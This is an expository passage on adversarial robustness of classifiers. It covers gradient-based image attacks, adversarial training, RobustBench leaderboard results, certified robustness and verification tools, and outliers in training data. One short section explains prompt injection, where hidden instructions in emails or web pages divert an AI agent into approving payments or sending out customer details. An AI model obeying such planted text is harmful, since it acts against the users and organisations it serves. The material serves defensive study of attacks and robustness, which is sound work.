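CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size, ignoring sign, is 0.1. The colour values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each by 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

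To lower the score, the attacker darkens every value with a positive weight and brightens every value with a negative one. Each change shifts the score by only 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003 on average, but all 3,072 shift it in the same direction, so the total is about 9.2. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, as is usual, this is enough to lower the probability that the picture is a cat from 99% to 1%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically shift the score by about 0.17, which would leave the probability close to 99%.

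Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an attacker who can change each input by at most ε can shift a linear model's output by up to ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The attacker can therefore shift the output further when the image is larger, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep neural networks fail in the same way because they consist largely of parts that behave almost linearly.

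The sum is correct for a linear model. Small changes can also add up in a deep network, but the sum can't fully explain why attacks work there. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear in the region around an image. The attacked images were many linear regions away from the originals, and the path towards them tended to cross more regions than a path in a random direction.

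*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a more recent, geometric explanation. The researchers repeatedly started with random noise and adjusted it until a network confidently classified it as, say, a cat. They then measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. If the images a network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space of possible images, every picture of a dog is very close to one of them.

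This account predicts that networks with narrower classes will be harder to attack, and Salvatore and colleagues found that pattern in 18 networks. But the pattern is a correlation, and they derived the link between the number of directions and the distance to the nearest "cat" only for a simplified shape, an ellipsoid. It is therefore uncertain whether narrowing a network's classes would make it robust.

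### Finding the change, and training against it

An attacker can read the best change to a linear model directly from its weights. With a deep network, the usual tool is the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. Developers use a similar calculation to train the network, except that they hold the images fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the loss. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The quickest version takes one step:

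δ = ε × sign(gradient)

A stronger version, called projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each and trimming any pixel change that exceeds the budget. The search can end at a change that is more damaging than similar changes but not the most damaging one the budget allows, so attackers often repeat it from several random starting points.

Researchers had studied attacks on learned classifiers since at least 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that deep networks were vulnerable too and named the altered images "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong class, and succeeded on every image they tried. The network classified every altered photograph in one set as an ostrich. They also altered handwritten digits so slightly that people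 could still read them easily, but the networks misclassified every one. When they instead added enough random noise to make the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that digits altered to fool one network often fooled others, with error rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks. Keeping a model secret therefore gives less protection, because an attacker without access to it can build a similar one, attack that, and try the results on the original.

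Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step search, which needs so little computation that images can be attacked throughout training. They trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked digits, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%, because random changes rarely push in the harmful direction.

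Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combine attack and defence in one formula for finding the parameters that make the worst-case loss as small as possible. In practice, developers attack each batch of training images with the multi-step search, adjust the parameters so that the network does better on the attacked versions, and repeat. This method, called adversarial training, is still the main defence. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation with the usual ten-step attack.

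On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and 64% against weaker attacks from other networks. To check whether their search for harmful changes to an image was missing worse ones, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The final losses were all close together, which they took as evidence that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better, but they accepted that isolated, more harmful changes might exist.

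### Robust accuracy and failed attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can check all of these changes. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of possible versions of one image has nearly 3,800 digits.

Testers run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly, and an attack then causes errors on 3,000 of those. The attack success rate is 3,000 out of 9,000, or 33%, and the measured robust accuracy is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. The 3,000 failures are certain because the tester has an altered image to prove each one. Some of the remaining 6,000 images may be safe from every permitted change, while others may still be classified correctly only because the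 attack was weak. A better attack could lower the measured accuracy to 50% or 5%, but the known failures would remain, so 60% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Mathematical proofs of robustness provide a lower bound.

Some defences weaken attacks without making the model robust. For example, a defence might round pixel values before they reach the network. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based search for images that cause errors has no direction to follow, although those images still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, or use a search that doesn't need gradients. Either is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

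Carlini and colleagues think that tests against non-adaptive attacks have very limited value, because existing attacks are tuned to older defences. They advise developers to try as hard as they can to break their own finished defence. This is hard, because people who have spent months on a defence are easily satisfied when the first attack fails.

Published defences against adversarial inputs have a poor record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that adaptive attacks evaded ten methods for detecting altered images, then broke seven of nine defences from a single conference in 2018, and later broke all thirteen defences in a sample from 2018 to 2020. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which described the attacks on the seven, also rejects limiting the attacker's computing time, because a defence is no more robust if an equally successful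 attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that applies the same test to every model, because many claims of robustness were unreliable. The test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The first three attacks use gradients and the fourth does not. The leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run their own search for each image, because a standard test would probably overestimate their robustness. It also accepts results from attacks that outsiders have designed for a particular model, and ranks models by the lowest accuracy under attack that anyone has found.

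These are some of the CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench as of 2 April 2026, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (first place) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
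| Neural ODE defence | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The standard model has the highest ordinary accuracy in the table, but it fails on every image under attack. Adversarial training has raised accuracy under attack from 44% in 2017 to almost 74%. Bartoldson and colleagues achieved the higher figure with a larger network and 300 million artificial training images.

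The last three rows show how a model can appear more robust than it is because a fixed test attacks it too weakly. MeanSparse, an addition to an already trained network, removes small variations in the network's internal signals. Under AutoAttack it seems to improve the leading model by 1.6 points, but under an attack fitted to it, the combination scores 0.6 points less than the leading model alone. The same thing happened when its developers added it to another network on the leaderboard, which scored 71.07% without it. With MeanSparse, that network scored 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the fitted attack.

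The neural ODE defence lost seven points when testers tried it on images they had altered to fool its underlying network. That network scores 66.56% without the defence, so the defence made it slightly worse. The k-winners model lost more than half its score when testers repeated a gradient-free attack 30 times. A buyer who looked only at the AutoAttack column would have preferred MeanSparse to the leader.

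In April the leaderboard was missing a model with a higher reported score. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 95.76% accuracy on unaltered images and 74.97% under AutoAttack with the same budget. The model is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. The paper's stated improvement of 3.9 points is over an older leader, and the lead over Bartoldson and colleagues is about 1.3 points. Much of that lead comes from longer training, as the same network reached only 72.17% after a fifth as many passes through the data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a June 2026 paper, still lists the model by Bartoldson and colleagues as number one on RobustBench.

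Robust accuracy may not be able to rise much above 74%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the results. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting there with current methods would take 25,000 of today's AI chips about 3,000 years. They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that in roughly 10% of all cases, the attack had changed the image so much that people no longer agreed with its original label. If this is right, 74% should be compared with about 90% rather than 100%, because a model that scored 100% would be giving some answers that people consider wrong. But the human study was small, and the prediction assumes that training methods don't improve.

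### What robustness costs

The leaderboard understates how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. Its leader is only 1.1 points less accurate than the standard model, but that standard model is a smaller and older network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards with better standard ones. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard above, the robust models were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best standard model, which gets 99.5% of images right, and 7.6 points less accurate than standard models of the same design. The equivalent gaps on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, were 17.9 and 8.5 points.

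For about half of the robust models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for a standard model of exactly the same design and used a closely related model instead. Leaving out these models raises the CIFAR-10 gap slightly, to 7.9 points. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models do better than average but are still about 6 points below the best standard model.

Accepting a robust model's lower accuracy on unattacked images is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough, which depends on the operational profile. If the best standard model fails on every attacked image, the leading robust model gets more images right overall only when more than about 7% of them are attacked. With the weaker standard model on the leaderboard, the threshold is 1.5%. These figures treat all errors as equally bad. If attackers choose the errors that do the most harm, as fraudsters do, robustness is worthwhile at a much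 lower rate of attack.

### Does a pixel budget measure what matters?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most papers on defences study "toy games" with no connection to a real security problem. Few attackers need their changes to be invisible or have to start from an image someone else has chosen. People who pirate boxing broadcasts, for example, can crop and refilm the picture as they like. A model that resists any change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail when someone crops the image, because cropping changes many pixels by far more than that.

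*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the budget gives attackers too much freedom. At 8/255, the changes are large enough for simple detectors to catch almost all of the altered images, so the attacks would rarely succeed in practice. But an attacker who knows about a detector will look for an image that fools both it and the classifier, and adaptive attackers have already evaded ten detection methods.

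Carlini and colleagues accept that the pixel budget does not match real threats very well, but defend it as a test case because everyone can agree on what it permits. Researchers can therefore compare defences and disprove each other's claims. They also think a model that fails within such a small budget will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker with more freedom. Croce and colleagues likewise call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. On this view, the test can reveal that a model is vulnerable, but most of the question remains open if the model passes. That seems right for image classifiers. It is less clearly right for other systems, whose attackers may have more freedom in some ways and less in others; a fraudster, for example, cannot make thousands of tiny adjustments to a claim form as an attacker can to an image.

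*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models with visible changes of any size, such as geometric patterns laid over the picture, image corruptions and artistic versions of the same object. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with a model ten times as large. At these rates, going from the smallest training set to the largest would help about as much as one tenfold increase in model size.

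The comparison is rough because the larger models also tended to have more training data, and neither figure separates the effect of size from that of data. The quality of the data seems to matter too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and models with about 155 times as much training data came close but did not match it. In a small comparison, six people identified over 93% of the objects even under the heaviest patterns, while several models got much worse under the lightest. Training a network on such patterns helped it with patterns of other shapes, but not with new colours.

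All 36 models were tested on the same kinds of change, and nobody searched for the worst change for each model. The results are therefore closer to an average case than to the worst case that robust accuracy is meant to measure, and an attacker would probably cause more errors.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether the boundaries robust classifiers place between classes match the ones people perceive. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet models and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the models confidently placed in different classes, for example "lion" and "race car". They then asked 60 participants to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

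The participants mostly agreed with each other. The majority view of the others predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The four models agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about what chance would produce. The design forces part of this result. Whenever two models give opposite answers, a person has to agree with exactly one of them, so the average for all four has to be about 50%. One model could still have agreed with people much more often than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose judgements followed one of the models, that model scored over 85%. In the real experiment, none of the four stood out.

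The better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust models were no closer to people in their judgements. These results are consistent with the RobustBench scores, because adversarial training controls a model's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, and the pictures were not restricted to that range. But a good robustness score is a poor reason to expect humanlike judgement on unusual images.

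The insurer needs a budget that fits its own attackers. It might assume that a fraudster can reword the description, change up to three other fields and submit five versions, as long as the claim still looks genuine and is for more than £5,000. Staff could then take the 160 frauds the model caught in testing and try to get them past it within these limits. If they succeeded with 70, recall would fall from 80% to 45%. That figure would be an upper bound on recall under attack, since more skilled staff might have succeeded with more. The model only just met its 80% requirement, so even one successful evasion would make it fail.

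### Language models

The same ideas apply to language models, but a budget is harder to set. Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 8/255, since replacing even one word is visible and can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Threat models for language models therefore tend to specify which text the attacker controls and what the attacker wants, and testers usually report the attack success rate.

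The main new threat is prompt injection: hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. An agent that handles insurance claims, for example, might read emails, invoices and web pages written by strangers. It receives this text through the same channel as the insurer's instructions, and the underlying model has no completely reliable way to tell them apart. If it treats a stranger's text as an instruction, it may do something the insurer never asked for, such as approve a payment or send out a customer's details. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only to something it will read. The agent may also act before anyone can catch the error, whereas a person can check a classifier's answer before using it.

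Defences have followed the same pattern as those for images. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that text-based defences that looked robust against fixed attacks have repeatedly failed against adaptive ones.

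## Mathematical guarantees against adversarial inputs

When an attack on a model fails, a better one might still succeed. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They allowed each pixel of an "8" to change by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran a 200-step gradient search from ten random starting points. The network still classified the worst image they found as an 8. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify the digit as a 2.

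Certified robustness is a proof, called a certificate, that no change to an image up to a given size will alter the model's prediction. For a model f, an image x and a size limit ε, this means that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than ε. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a certificate.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If testers can certify 5,000 of the 6,000 images that withstood the attack in the earlier example, the model's robust accuracy is between 50% and 60%, and no attack within the budget can reduce its accuracy on the test images below 50%.

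### Following ranges through a network

The simplest way to get a certificate is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through each neuron instead of a single value. Suppose a neuron computes x₁ − x₂, and the attacker can set x₁ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The difference is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the model changes its answer only when the difference falls below 0.05, these bounds prove that no permitted change can alter the answer, without testing each of the infinitely many possible inputs.

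Neurons usually multiply their inputs by weights and add a constant, b. If each input has a midpoint m and a half-width r, the neuron's range is given by

midpoint = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + b

half-width = |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …

In the example, the weights are 1 and −1, so the midpoint is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the half-width is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives the same range. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and the method applies it to both ends of the range. The method certifies the image if the lowest possible score for its class is above the highest possible score for every other class. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

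Interval arithmetic gives ranges that are too wide when the same variable appears twice. Suppose one neuron computes a = x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and another computes b = x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. A third neuron subtracts b from a. Interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 0.8, but a − b always equals 2x₂, so the true range is 0.2 to 0.6. To reach 0, x₁ would have to be 0.4 in one neuron and 0.6 in the other at the same time. If the model's threshold were 0.1, the input would be safe, but interval arithmetic could not certify it. In a deep network, this excess width can build up from layer to layer until the ranges are useless.

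Gowal and colleagues got around this by training networks to have tight ranges. They added the worst-case scores from the interval calculation to the training loss, and slowly raised the budget from zero. On CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8/255, this raised certified accuracy from 21.8% to 32.0%. The method was much less successful on ImageNet. With images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and a budget of only 1/255, certified accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 0.1% for a model that always gives the same answer.

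Several later methods train with narrower ranges, which gives up some of the guarantee for accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares four interval-based methods, each tuned for both goals. The plain interval method was still among the best for users who wanted higher ordinary accuracy, but two newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, were better for users who put guarantees first.

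### Exact answers and their cost

Interval bounds can fail to certify a safe input. Complete verification, given enough time, either proves that no harmful change exists or finds one.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a complete method for ReLU networks. A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once a solver chooses one of these behaviors for each ReLU, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether a harmful input exists with that combination. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

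Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem, a standard type of logic puzzle, into a ReLU network that can produce a particular output only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to verify every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly. Anyone can check whether a given input is harmful by running the network on it, but it is hard to show that no harmful input exists.

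Reluplex puts off splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as possible, which typically avoids the worst case of having to split them all. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest. They tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Proving one property for 41 of the networks took more than four days in total, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

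Current tools mostly combine the two approaches. They calculate bounds that take little computation, split the problem into a neuron's two cases if the bounds are inconclusive, and repeat for each case, where the bounds are tighter. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

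### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It builds a new classifier around an existing one, as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on each noisy copy.
3. Answer with the most common class.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the new classifier's answer, where

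R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

p_A is the probability that a noisy copy is assigned the most common class, and p_B is the probability for the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A, a safe simplification is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With noise of σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof uses the worst classifier that could have produced the observed probability, which has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image by a distance d, the probability of the original class can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a change of size 1 could lower it from 99% to 63%, so the answer would stay the same. At 1.16 it could reach 50%, so the guarantee ends there. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify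 a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

The result holds for any original classifier, however large, but nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence limit in the formula. If 99,000 copies get the same class, the limit is slightly below 0.99 and the radius falls to about 1.145. A radius calculated this way has at most a 0.1% chance of being too large, so certifying 10,000 images would produce at most ten false certificates on average.

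The sample size also limits the radius. With noise of 0.5, the certified radius is only about 1.9 even if all 100,000 copies get the same class. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Making a prediction took 0.15 seconds because it used only 100 copies, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time. An attacker may be able to make it decline far more often.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3, they could certify only 12%, and the extra noise needed lowered ordinary accuracy to 44%. These radii are small for large pictures. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255 is a change of about 1.5, three times the 0.5 radius.

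More recent versions use a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to clean up noisy pictures, to remove the noise before classification. Developers can then use a strong existing classifier, such as the one in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which has 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet. The cleaned pictures still differ from ordinary ones because the diffusion model makes errors in estimating the noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improved certified accuracy on three image collections, including ImageNet, by training the classifier to handle these errors.

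### What certified accuracy costs

One CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 32.64% of test images correctly under attack, and its developers can prove that 32.24% would withstand any attack the benchmark allows. The difference is 40 of the 10,000 test images, so better attacks could lower its score by at most 0.4 percentage points. But its accuracy on unaltered images is 44.73%, compared with 93.68% for the leader.

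Ladner and colleagues give figures for six newer networks, which they describe as state of the art. A verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each image:

| Images and budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
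| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a budget of 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it isn't necessarily less robust, because the verifier left more images undecided for the larger network. If all the undecided images were safe, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6% and the standard one's 72.6%.

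At a perturbation budget of 8/255, certified accuracy has risen only from 32.0% to 35.5% since 2018. Meanwhile, adversarial training, which provides no proofs, has raised accuracy under attack from 44% to almost 74%. The RobustBench leader is probably much more robust than any of the certified networks, although nobody can prove it. A new attack would have to fool the leader on more than half of the images it still gets right before it did worse than the best certified network. For most buyers, a certificate does not justify using a network that classifies only 57% of ordinary images correctly.

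### How large a network can be

Competitions show which networks verification tools can handle. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven entered in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and the organisers found no incorrect results from it in the main track.

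The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 cases for this network, but some of them allowed changes to only a single pixel. Small networks can also be hard to verify. The competition's vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, yet α,β-CROWN could certify only 123 of 200 images at a budget of 1/255.

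Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This could be a real advance or a fault in the tool. The benchmark makes it hard to tell which, because its designers removed the images for which they could find a successful attack. The organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers, and the winner had one. Verifiers can have bugs. Many also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run networks, so a proof may not hold for an input very close to the boundary between two classes. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

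Mathematical guarantees are still far from covering language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most defences for these models have no provable guarantees and that formal verification so far works only on small networks. It does expect proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives one reason for the difficulty, which is that bounds become too loose to be useful as they pass through a transformer's attention layers. The paper's own certificates cover only the final part of the classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs.

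The competition's text benchmark has a similar limit. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The tools try to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the lists for a sentence and its paraphrases. They proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a paraphrase that wasn't used to build the box may fall outside it, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

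### Does a proof settle the matter?

A certificate covers one specified kind of change to one known input, so a certificate for small pixel changes gives no guarantee against cropping. Certified accuracy is measured on test images, so it is only an estimate for new images, and only if they come from the same distribution.

A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Katz and colleagues define local robustness as giving the same label to every input near a given one, whether or not the label is correct. Testers can include correctness in certified accuracy because they know the labels of their test images, but nobody knows the label of a new image. A fraud model that approves every claim could be certified for any claim and any budget. More realistically, if the insurer's model wrongly passes a fraudulent claim, a certificate would prove only that the model would also pass slightly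 altered versions.

These objections are weaker for narrow control tasks, where engineers can state the right behaviour for whole regions of inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds. Katz and colleagues proved for 42 networks that if the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never advises that the way is clear. This proof needs no labelled examples and covers every point in the region. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could still miss an error between the tested points. Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to find an error in one network, whose advice for one input was inconsistent with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

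Some proofs cover the entire input range. One 2026 benchmark has 12 small networks, each with two to six inputs, that serve as safety certificates for control systems. Verification tools had to determine whether the safety conditions hold in every state within the system's limits. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving that the conditions hold in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

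Such a proof can still mislead if the requirement is wrong or the model of the physical system is inaccurate. Katz and colleagues found that 35 ACAS Xu networks violated one property, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the requirement had been too strict. In another benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 cases about the stability of a drone's controller. The proofs model the drone with a small neural network trained to approximate its motion, and they don't cover the error in that approximation.

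The insurer could use this approach for a small part of its problem. If its model is a small network with a few numerical inputs, the insurer could try to prove that a higher number of earlier claims never lowers the fraud score, whatever the other inputs are. The competition includes a benchmark with similar requirements for networks used in databases and video streaming, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 cases. But the insurer can't prove that its model catches fraud, because it can't write down a rule for which claims are fraudulent, as engineers can for which aircraft are too close.

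## Outliers in training data and in use

People use the word "outlier" for at least four different problems, and a single insurance claim can cause all of them. For example, a crane drops its load on a house, and the owner makes an honest claim of £180,000 for the roof, unlike any claim the insurer has received before.

If a clerk mistypes the amount of a claim as £1,800,000, the insurer should correct the recording error or, if nobody can find the right figure, discard the figure before training. With the right amount, the claim is a rare but genuine case. It belongs in the training data once staff have settled it, because a model trained without large honest claims may learn that large claims are fraudulent. Rain may have blurred the owner's photographs, which makes them corrupted inputs. The model should still reach the decision that would be right with sharp photographs. When the claim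 first arrives, it is a kind of input the model never trained on, so the model should leave the decision to a person.

The insurer can't always use the numbers to tell these cases apart. A claim for £1,800,000 could be a typing error or a real claim for a block of flats. If staff delete every claim that is far from the rest, they remove the crane claim along with the typing errors, and the model gets worse on the claims that involve the most money. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) defines outliers as points, "accidentally or maliciously added", that deviate from the distribution of the others. This definition covers typing errors and planted records, but not honest claims that are unusual.

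### How far one bad value can move an estimate

Statisticians worked on bad values in data long before neural networks. For example, five claims of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 thousand pounds have a mean and a median of 12 thousand. Replacing the largest claim with 1 million pounds raises the mean to 209.2 thousand but leaves the median at 12 thousand.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone has to replace to move the estimate as far as they like. Replacing one value is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point approaches zero as the dataset grows. The median's breakdown point is about half. Replacing two of the five claims can move the median no lower than 10 and no higher than 14, but replacing three can move it anywhere.

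Influence is how much one extra value changes an estimate, depending on where that value lies. Adding a sixth claim of size z to the original five changes the mean by (z − 12)/6, which has no limit. The median moves by at most 0.5, however large z is. To calculate the formal version, called the influence function, statisticians give the new value a tiny weight and divide the change in the estimate by that weight. They also check the breakdown point, because an estimate with bounded influence can still have a low one.

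In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed the usual model of contaminated data:

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

In a dataset where a share ε of the values is bad, the good values follow a distribution G and the bad values follow a distribution H, which can be any distribution. Suppose G is normal and ε is 10%. Even if every bad value is enormous, the median of a very large sample moves by only about 0.14 standard deviations of the good data, while the mean can move by any amount. Collecting more data doesn't remove the median's shift, because the share of bad values stays at 10%.

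In exchange for its resistance to outliers, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision on clean, normally distributed data. Huber's estimator is a compromise between the two. It penalises small errors by their square, as the mean does, but large errors only in proportion to their size, which caps the influence of any single point.

Robust estimates can also mislead when an outlier is genuine. The median withstands an outlier by ignoring its size, which is right for a typing error but wrong for a real claim. If the claim for 1,000 is real, the insurer owes 1,046 thousand pounds in total, while five times the median is only 60 thousand. An insurer that set its premiums by the median would collect far too little to cover its claims.

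Methods for removing outliers need testing too, and random errors are a weak test. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (Saupe, 2025) examined methods that clean up people's ratings of picture quality by discarding unreliable raters or giving them less weight. Developers usually test such methods by adding random ratings and measuring how much the result changes. In one such comparison, the method less affected by random changes to individual scores was more affected by raters who clicked at random.

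The amount that a method's results change can also be a misleading measure of its reliability. In a test with added spammers, the results of a method standardized by the International Telecommunication Union changed least, but its error against the true quality was about twice that of the other methods. Saupe therefore searched for the ratings that would do the most damage, repeating each attack on 250 sampled datasets, and found large differences between methods. As with attacks on images, the search may have missed a worse attack.

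### Outliers planted on purpose

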